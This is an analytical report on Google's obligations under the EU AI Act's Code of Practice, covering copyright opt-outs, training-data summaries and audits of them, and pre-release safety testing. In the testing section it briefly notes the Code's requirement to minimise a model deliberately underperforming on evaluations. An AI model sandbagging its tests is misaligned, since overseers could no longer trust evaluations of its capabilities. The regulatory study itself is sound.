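If the newspaper uses robots.txt to block Google's Search crawler, Google stops collecting its pages for training, but the newspaper may also lose its place in the search results. Schrepel quotes Szpunar's finding that Google uses the same bots to gather pages for search and for the chatbot. Robots.txt alone can't separate the two uses, because it deals with who may fetch a page. According to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026), Google itself said in October 2026 that robots.txt covers crawling, not how a company uses the content afterwards.

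Google's solution is Google-Extended, a name that a website can list in robots.txt as though it were a separate crawler. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a way to tell Google whether it may use the pages it has collected to train Gemini and to ground answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. The newspaper adds two lines that name Google-Extended and disallow the whole site. Google continues to crawl and list the pages but does not use them for future Gemini models.

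The newspaper also disappears as a source for grounded answers in the Gemini app. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google offers no way to refuse training while allowing grounding. Microsoft is introducing separate settings for the two.

Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. The newspaper needs a separate opt-out for those, in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. According to Southern's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (2026), Google began offering it in June 2026, at first without the click data a publisher would need to decide whether to use it.

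| What the newspaper does | Google Search listing | Training of future Gemini models | Grounded answers in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Kept | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blocks Google's search crawler | At risk | No newly crawled pages | No newly crawled pages | No newly crawled pages |
| Disallows Google-Extended | Kept | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
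| Disallows Google-Extended and opts out in Search Console | Kept | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Google-Extended was available to the newspaper before Google signed the Code. By signing, Google committed to following robots.txt, which the AI Office can now check, and to explaining its controls publicly. The newspaper can also complain if those controls fail. The Code does not require Google to separate training from grounding, does not cover AI Overviews, and does not help when another website has copied the articles without the opt-out.

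On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a simpler opt-out, a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of AI training by every participating company. An Anthropic engineer wrote the specification and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. Google plans to support the entry in early 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

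Google will treat the shared entry as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the website has set Google-Extended separately, so a newspaper that uses only the shared entry will also drop out of grounded Gemini answers. In its announcement, Google called the proposal consistent with the Code, which it said recognises robots.txt as a primary way to opt out (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). On this point at least, Google now cites the Copyright chapter to support its own approach.

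### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice concerns Gemini. The Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, and the Court heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

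The publisher, Like Company, gave the example of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise it, Gemini added pool dimensions and critics' worries that were not in the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

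Szpunar's advice of 3 November 2026, as summarised by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of them anyway. Szpunar also advises that anyone may repeat facts, but that Google may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini gets around a technical barrier to reach an article, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

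Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented Szpunar's opinion as a defeat for Google. That is fair for one part, since he also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to their reuse. But Rijo notes that the dolphin example probably fails Szpunar's test, and Szpunar largely sided with developers on training.

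The opinion weakens Google's complaint about the Code. Szpunar derived much the same conditions from existing law as the Code contains: lawful access, respect for technical barriers and compliance with robots.txt. He also made a provider's liability for answers depend partly on its precautions, so the Code's duty to install safeguards looks less like a departure from the law than it did in 2025.

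The judges have not ruled yet. If they follow his advice and decline to answer the questions on training, his view of Article 4 will remain influential but not binding. If they instead decided that the exception does not cover training, developers would generally need licences for works they copy in the EU, and the Code would be far more lenient than the law.

### The competition inquiry and the missing list

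A right to opt out is of little use to a publisher that can't afford to use it. The Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content under competition law since December 2025. In summer 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out from AI search, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough.

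Schrepel thinks Szpunar should have considered this investigation. Szpunar's opinion concludes that publishers are in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles, but also notes that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site is displayed in search. Schrepel thinks a publisher that refuses risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot can use another publisher's articles instead. His criticism is less convincing for training, because Google-Extended lets a publisher refuse without leaving Search. It is stronger for AI answers within Search, where the opt-out is new and publishers know little about what they would lose by using it.

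The inquiry could matter more to Google than the Copyright chapter. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, compared with 3% under the AI Act. It could also require Google to do what the Code only encourages with regard to search engines.

In December 2025 the Commission also began consulting on which machine-readable opt-outs, other than robots.txt, companies must recognise, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports. With an official list, Google would know which signals its crawlers have to look for, and rightsholders would know which ones are worth using. The process had apparently not produced a settled standard by November 2026, when, according to Cornelißen, Szpunar said uniform standards were still on their way. Without an agreed list, robots.txt remains the only opt-out method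 the Code requires by name.

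## Whether the rules expose trade secrets

Walker also warned that the rules could expose trade secrets, but the Code itself exposes very little. A signatory shares the sensitive details of a model only with officials, who must keep them confidential, and gives companies that build on the model a less detailed version. The most detailed public disclosure, the training data summary, comes from the AI Act and applies to Meta and xAI as well as Google. In the two summaries it had published by August 2026, Google did not name any dataset or outside website it used.

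### Who sees the Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to fill in the Model Documentation Form, or record the same information in another format, by the time they release a model in the EU. They must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the release.

The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build on the model. A few sample fields show how the level of detail varies:

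| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, the highest being over 1 trillion | The same range |
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description |
| Main stages of training | About 400 words | About 400 words | Nothing |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
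| How the company obtained and selected its data | About 300 words | About 300 words | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | Nothing |
| Cleaning and filtering of the data | General description | General description | General description |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | General description |

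By default, companies that build on the model receive the part of its documentation meant for them. The AI Office must request information, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs for its work at that time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

A company building on the model can also ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The signatory normally has 14 days to answer, but may still protect its trade secrets. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this information.

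Model providers asked in February 2025 to report model size in broad bands, and the drafters allowed this for disclosures to everyone except the AI Office. Here the Code requires less detail than the Act, because Annex XII of the Act lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the facts that companies building on a model should receive, and does not mention ranges. Annex XI requires every provider, whether or not it signed the Code, to document much the same facts for the AI Office as the Code's form does, so Meta has to record them too.

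Some of Google's customers are also its rivals. A rival that builds a product on Gemini might learn from the form that the model has more than a trillion parameters and that Google removes duplicates from its training data. Neither fact would do much to help it build a competing model.

### Confidentiality and redactions

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. The article includes a few exceptions taken from EU trade secret law, such as one for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

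An official could still leak a document, or a hacker could steal one. This risk is smaller because the AI Office does not automatically collect a copy of the form for every model. The Commission's power to demand any provider's weights and source code is a more serious risk, because these are worth far more to a thief than anything in the form.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office their Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports. They also publish summarised versions if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. The company makes these cuts itself, but the AI Office has the full documents and can see what was removed.

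### The summary that every provider must publish

The Act requires the training data summary, but the Code doesn't specify its contents. The Commission specified them in a separate template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code came out and six days before Walker's statement. The template requires more public detail than anything in the Code, so Walker may have had it in mind when he complained about trade secrets.

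One question on the template is whether the provider has signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs, so the Commission must have expected non-signatories to complete the template too. xAI and Meta both answered no, xAI in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Meta in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, from the first pass over huge amounts of data to later fine-tuning. It does not have to cover material that a model only looks up while answering a question. The provider must give:

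- **Size:** one of three ranges for each type of content. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Licensed data:** whether the company has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content.
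- **Other private datasets:** the names of the main ones that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest.
- **Crawled data:** the names and behaviour of the crawlers, the period of collection, the kinds of site, and a list of the most-scraped domains.
- **User data:** whether the company trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products.
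- **Synthetic data:** which AI models produced it.
- **Processing:** how the company respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The domain list covers the top 10% of domains by how much content the company took from each. If Google's crawlers had collected training data from ten million domains, the list would contain a million names. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

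### How the template protects secrets

The Commission requires less detail about data sources that are more secret. Companies must name large public datasets, which anyone can download, but need to disclose very little about licensed data, since the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

Providers also don't have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources. The mix is arguably the most valuable secret, because rivals would like to know how much code or mathematics went into a strong model. The domain list would show rivals which sites a company used heavily, but not how much it took from each or how it filtered the text.

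However, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies could not tell whether the rule on domains required them to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together. If Google ranked all domains together by file size for a model like Gemini, a few video sites could outweigh thousands of newspapers.

Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for an open internet, had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a stricter template with separate lists for text, images and video. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) argues that the final wording lets companies choose the measure that reveals least, and that the AI Office, under pressure from industry, put trade secrets and simple rules ahead of meaningful disclosure. The template's many broad ranges and general descriptions support that criticism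 and weaken Google's warning about trade secrets.

### Google's late summaries

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after the duty began to apply, so it should have published a summary by the day of release. Instead it gave a short description in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which called the data for the first stage of training a "large-scale, diverse collection".

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes another passage from the card, which lists the kinds of source: public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, synthetic data, and data from Google's own business and staff. OpenAI and Mistral had published similarly brief descriptions for their new models. Open Future found that none of the three descriptions came close to the detail the template requires, although all three companies had signed the Code.

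When researchers at Stanford CRFM asked Google directly how it acquires data, Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods". The researchers gave Google a score of 0 for that question in their *Google Transparency Report*.

In March 2026 there was still no summary from Google, OpenAI or xAI, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported. They presumed that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The dates fit that explanation:

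| Model | EU release | Date on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 |
| Google's Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 (second version) |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |

Google marked both of its summaries as first versions. It published the one for Gemini 3 Pro more than seven months late, and the one for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, two days before enforcement began.

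The extra time for older models does not excuse the delay, because Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro gives November 2025 as the release date and confirms that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. Nor does the Commission's promise of some patience with signatories in the first year, because that promise covered the Code's measures and the summary is a duty under the Act.

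xAI was on time with Grok 4.5. It updated the document on 12 August, the day it released Grok 4.6, according to SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which carries the company's new name. In this case signing the whole Code did not make Google more punctual than a company that had signed only the safety chapter.

### What the summaries reveal and omit

Google discloses that it trained Gemini 3 Pro on text, images, audio and video, and that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. It used private datasets on subjects including mathematics and scientific reasoning, and synthetic data generated by Gemini 3 models and by internal models it does not name. It also trains on users' chats in the Gemini app, subject to its privacy policy and, where the law requires it, their consent.

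Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that Google chose the highest range for text, over 10 trillion tokens. Meta, OpenAI and the developers of SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, chose the same range, so Google's choice reveals little about Gemini.

The three companies' answers to the more demanding questions compare as follows:

| Question in the template | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | xAI, Grok 4.5 | Meta, Muse Spark |
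|---|---|---|---|
| Which large public datasets? | Names sectors, such as education and law | Public internet sources | A mix of public, licensed and Meta's own data |
| Which domains did you scrape most? | Names the same sectors | Names kinds of site, such as patent databases | Links to a page about its crawlers |
| When did you collect crawled data? | Gives only the end of the model's knowledge | January 2024 to June 2026 | Up to June 2026 |
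| Which products supplied user data? | Google products, such as the Gemini app | Grok | Services such as Facebook and Instagram |
| How did you respect opt-outs? | Describes robots.txt and Google-Extended | Says it respects opt-outs, with X users as an example | Links to the page about its crawlers |

None of the three companies names a large public dataset or lists domains. Google's answer on opt-outs is the most specific, which may reflect its commitments under the Copyright chapter. xAI is more exact than Google about dates.

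Google's 2026 summary for Gemma 4 has the same title as its Gemini summary and almost the same wording. The description of the most-scraped domains is identical. A reader can't tell from the two documents whether Google trained its open and closed models on different data.

Google also used one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The European Commission allows this if the summaries would be identical. If a later model was trained on additional data, the provider has to describe that data separately. Google says the later models build on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to their model cards, but it does not describe any additional data in the summary.

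### The AI Accountability Lab's audit

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. The lab believed another 20 models needed a summary, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline. No provider had listed the websites it crawled.

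The researchers had trouble even finding the summaries. They came across Google's more or less by accident on a separate page, although the Commission wants companies to publish each summary prominently and with the model.

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* describes how it works:

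1. The researchers split the template into its separate pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them, such as whether the company gives its name and whether its links work.
2. They gave each question a weight from 1 to 25 according to its importance.
3. They assigned each question to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension towards a usefulness score.
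4. They add up the weighted points and express each score as a percentage of the maximum.

A score of 60% earns a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+. A C means the document has major limitations and the researchers do not consider it transparent or useful.

The lab evaluated Google's summary on 4 August, in AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), and Meta's on 21 July, in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026):

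| Part of the summary | Google, Gemma 4 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency on public datasets | 7% | 32% |
| Transparency on crawled data | 60% | 56% |
| Transparency on user data | 45% | 86% |
| Transparency on synthetic and other data | 78% | 16% |
| Transparency on data processing | 90% | 66% |
| Overall transparency | 59.5% (C) | 53.6% (C) |
| Overall usefulness | 53.6% (C) | 48.6% (D+) |

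AI Accountability Lab gave xAI's Grok 4.5 a C for both qualities in its early December list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Gemma 4 has moved up to a C+ for transparency, and Gemini 3 Pro has the same grades. Google, which signed the whole code, therefore does slightly better than xAI and Meta, but most models from Anthropic, another full signatory, have the same grades as Meta's.

The totals can overstate how much a company discloses if it fills in the easy fields. Google scored 60% on crawled data without naming any domains, partly because the researchers assume an answer is correct unless something contradicts it. Google's score for public datasets, where it named none, better indicates what a rightsholder can learn.

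The grades aren't legal findings either. The researchers chose the weights, and Gahntz, one of the researchers, works for Mozilla, which had campaigned for a stricter template. They also make occasional mistakes, such as calling Muse Spark by the name of a Microsoft model in their comment on it. But anyone can check the main omissions by opening the summaries.

By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and considered 46 models to be missing one. Google accounted for 14 of the 46, more than any other company, including the video generator Veo 3.1 and several models for robots. The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades, because the list includes a Flash-Lite model that Google's Gemini 3 Pro summary appears to cover and leaves out Meta's Muse Wonder, although the lab shows no summary for it. Even allowing for some errors, Google seems to have a good deal left to publish.

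### Whether more detail would help rivals

Google might defend its vague answers by arguing that a full list of domains would help competitors. Google has spent decades crawling the web for its search engine and may know better than newer companies which sites are worth using.

Open Future doubts that such lists contain any secrets. It argues that all the major developers use much the same data in the first and largest stage of training, namely everything publicly available that they can get. Their lists would then be nearly identical, and nobody would lose an advantage by publishing them.

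This is plausible for ordinary web pages, but Open Future could not check it because no major developer had published a list. The argument is weaker for later stages of training, where developers use smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. The template already protects much of that material, since companies don't have to name private datasets that are not publicly known.

Two small developers, the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open model Apertus, filled in the template well enough to earn some of the lab's highest grades. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded companies should be able to do the same. This answers complaints about the work involved but not about secrecy, because openness is part of what Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative offer, whereas Google sells access to a closed model.

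Google's bigger difficulty is that the Commission already weighed trade secrets against disclosure when it wrote the template, and still required the list of domains. The field has no exception for companies that consider their list confidential. Google could argue in court that a list of perhaps a million names goes beyond the "summary" the Act requires. But until a court agrees, the AI Office can treat the missing list as a breach, ask for a correction and impose a fine.

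### Whether more detail would help litigants

A list of domains would help people who want to sue. The AI Accountability Lab mentions Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summaries do not show whether it scraped Reddit. None of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in any summary the lab had read by August.

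The Act gives little weight to companies' interest in keeping evidence from people who might sue them. Recital 107 says the summary should help copyright holders and others "to exercise and enforce their rights". A lawsuit is one way to enforce a right, so the risk of being sued doesn't entitle a company to withhold what the template requires.

Like Company, the Hungarian publisher in a dispute with Google, could consult Google's summary, as Szpunar suggests rightsholders do. It would learn that Google used public websites in education, government, law and research, but not whether its own site was among them.

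Even a complete list might not help a small publisher, since its site could fall outside the top 10%. A listed domain would not prove that Google used a particular article, but it would give the publisher a reason to investigate further.

### Whether a general summary serves its purpose

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that current laws, including the AI Act, mostly require descriptions of training data rather than access to it, and that these descriptions often can't achieve the laws' stated aims. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter.

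They also point out that outsiders can hardly check a description. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing it, so testing the model doesn't reveal what is missing from the summary. The AI Office can demand documents from the company, but the European Commission has ruled out checking work by work whether a provider used specific content.

The template requires less information than many rightsholders need, and Google's summaries contain less than it requires. A stricter template would not help much if companies could still list sectors when asked for names.

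The summaries still give some useful information about a company's general practice. Users can learn that Google, Meta and xAI train on their conversations or posts, and publishers can learn which opt-outs Google respects. The summaries fail mainly when someone wants to know about a particular website or work.

The European Commission recommends that a provider tell rightsholders, on request, whether it scraped a domain that is not on its published list. Shen and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which a person submits a document and receives a yes or no answer. An answer about one newspaper's website would tell the newspaper what it needs to know while revealing almost nothing to competitors. The Commission made answering such requests voluntary, however, and Google does not offer to do so in either of its summaries.

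## Whether the safety duties slow the release of models

Walker's remaining reservation was about "steps that slow approvals". No official has to approve a Gemini model before Google releases it in Europe, so the Code can delay a release only through the work it requires beforehand. That work could delay a release by several weeks if Google started it late, but Google already did part of it before signing. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of models that reached Europe late or not at all, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any of them.

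### What "approvals" could mean

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Google gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, and can release the model without waiting for an answer. A slow review therefore cannot delay a model the way slow licensing can delay a new drug. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later, but only by using its enforcement powers.

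The approvals mentioned in the chapter are internal. Its glossary defines a Framework or Model Report as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If Google meant these approvals, which is the reading that best fits the text, its complaint was that the Code gives its managers more to review before a launch.

Walker may also have had the Act in mind, since his sentence covered both the Act and the Code. The Act requires makers of some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, to get a certificate from an outside body before they can sell them. But those rules apply to finished products, not to models like Gemini, and the EU has postponed them.

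Third, a company that risks a fine might seek the AI Office's informal approval before a launch, even though no rule requires it to, and a small office might answer slowly. This fear is reasonable, but GovAI's data can't be used to test it because they end before the Commission could impose fines.

### The steps before a release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which defines risk tiers and describes the safeguards for each. The Framework also includes an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. The company has to confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company that already has a Framework only has to keep it up to date and reassess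 it at least once a year.

Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It always includes the four listed in the Code, and it searches for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate" on a scale the company chooses.

Testing probably takes the longest of the safety duties. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but doesn't set a fixed minimum. A company can test for several risks at once.

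The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. This step could delay a launch indefinitely, but the company makes the decision itself.

Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The chapter's examples include filtering what a model produces, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages. Google also has to protect unreleased weights from thieves, including a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Most of this protection is permanent infrastructure, so Google wouldn't have to rebuild it for each model.

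Independent outside evaluators normally test the model too, and need the same adequate time and access as the company's own testers. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code came out.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

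The second exception means that a shortage of evaluators can delay a launch but can't block it.

In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The full report is due by the release date. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver it up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks.

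The company also has to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. One way to do this is to assign the monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This is mostly a one-off reorganisation, though an independent executive might object to a launch. In October 2026 the European Commission published guidance with a checklist for this measure, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, because the measure was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

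### After the release

If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
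| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines can't delay the release of a model that is already on the market, but an incident may force the company to reassess the model.

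The rule on updates matters more for Google's release schedule. If Google changes a model in a way that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it has to complete a new assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. Google revises Gemini often, so it could have to do this several times a year. Smaller changes don't trigger the rule, and Google can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

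A company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months. Model providers had objected in February 2025 to repeating evaluations on a schedule, and the drafters partly accommodated them. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if the model counts as similarly safe, or if the company will release a more capable one in less than a month.

### A Gemini model from threshold to incident

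Suppose Google is training a new Gemini model, plans to release it in the EU on 2 March 2027, and six weeks later learns of a serious cyberattack that involved it. A real training run would probably leave more time between the notification and the tests. The deadlines would fall as follows:

| Date | What Google does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Learns that the training run will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing yet |
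| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission, as the Act requires | The notification |
| 25 January to 19 February | Tests the model for 20 business days, alongside outside evaluators | Nothing |
| By 15 February | Confirms its updated Framework | An unredacted copy within five business days, by 22 February |
| 22 February to 1 March | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and finishes the Model Report | Nothing |
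| 2 March | Releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim report with the full one by 23 March |
| 15 April | Learns that criminals used the model in a serious cyberattack | Nothing yet |
| By 20 April | Describes the attack and its response so far | The first incident report |
| By 18 May | Continues to investigate | An update |
| 28 May | Resolves the incident | Nothing yet |
| By 27 July | Completes its analysis of the cause | The final incident report |
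| By 2 September | Reviews the model's risks again | An updated Model Report, unless Google has already sent one or an exception applies |
| By 2 March 2028 | Reassesses its Framework | Any updated version within five business days of confirmation |

Google could miss its launch date in three ways. If it had no evaluators by late January and kept a public call for them open for 20 business days before testing, it would lose about four weeks. If the tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Google would have to add safeguards and test them, which might take another month. If it confirmed a new Framework late, it would have to wait until two weeks after the confirmation to launch.

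Google can avoid the first and third delays because it knows long in advance that a leading model will pass the threshold. The chapter is meant to cause the second delay. Preparing the Model Report is less likely to hold up a launch, since Google could use the 15-day extension if the AI Office trusts the company.

Google would probably have to update the Model Report early because of the attack in April, since the chapter lists serious incidents among the reasons for doing so. If Google were about to release a successor with similar weaknesses, it would have to take the attack into account for that model too, which could delay the release.

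### What Google already did

Google was already using the second version of its safety framework when it signed the Code, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), commits the company to test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before an external release.

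Parts of the 2026 framework may be a response to the Code. For example, Google now considers a new assessment when added capabilities could materially undermine its justification for accepting a model's risks, wording that closely follows the Code's. Google also recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, two of the threats that signatories must guard against under the Code. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a GovAI staff member, notes that earlier versions recommended a lower level of security. The current framework is therefore poor evidence of how much Google would do without the Code.

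Before the Code, Google was less strict about reporting on its models than about testing them. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised in Seoul in 2024 to disclose such information. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. A month later Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Under the Code, Google must write up its evidence for officials by the day of release, or soon after if it gets an extension.

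By October 2026 Google was publishing much more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and came out in the month of the model's general release. It covers all four risks named in the Code and has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its title resembles "Safety and Security Model Report", the Code's full name for a Model Report. Google may have expanded its reports for reasons other than the Code, including its new models' greater capabilities, but this one shows that it can prepare such a report in time for a launch.

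The following table compares Google's framework with the Code:

| Step | Google's own framework | What the Code adds | Could the addition delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | In place since May 2024, with a review at least once a year | Forecasts for each risk tier, and an unredacted copy for the AI Office | Very unlikely |
| Testing | Tests for dangerous capabilities before a new model's first release | Estimates of likelihood and severity, and a suggested 20 business days | Yes, if Google would otherwise test for less time |
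| Decision on risk | An internal body has to accept the remaining risk | A detailed justification for the AI Office | Slightly |
| Outside evaluation | Where "required or appropriate" | The normal rule, with two exceptions | Yes, if Google engages evaluators late |
| Report to officials | Google "aims" to tell authorities about certain serious, unmitigated risks | A report on every model with systemic risk, by release | Slightly |
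| Incidents | Monitors models after release | Fixed deadlines of 2 to 15 days | No |

Outside evaluation is the addition most likely to affect Google's schedule, because it depends on people Google doesn't employ. It continues after release, when Google has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Google normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

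Some of this work also helps companies, including xAI, comply with American state laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and the document that California's frontier AI law requires. Google has kept to a single safety framework instead of writing a separate one for regulators, which the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed. Only part of the work on these documents is therefore due to the EU.

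### Evidence on delayed launches

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied 375 large language models, using American releases as the benchmark (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, 11% of the models (about 41) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK.

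The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, accounted for most of the delays with a regulatory cause. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slow clarification of how the law applies to training and running language models. In nine cases, the main cause was a shortage of computing power, a lack of support for the necessary languages, or an unfinished product, rather than regulation.

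The UK is a useful comparison because it kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit but has no equivalent of the AI Act. Even if the Act explained the whole difference between the EU and the UK, it would account for only about 15 of 375 models, and GovAI's findings don't suggest that it explains the whole difference.

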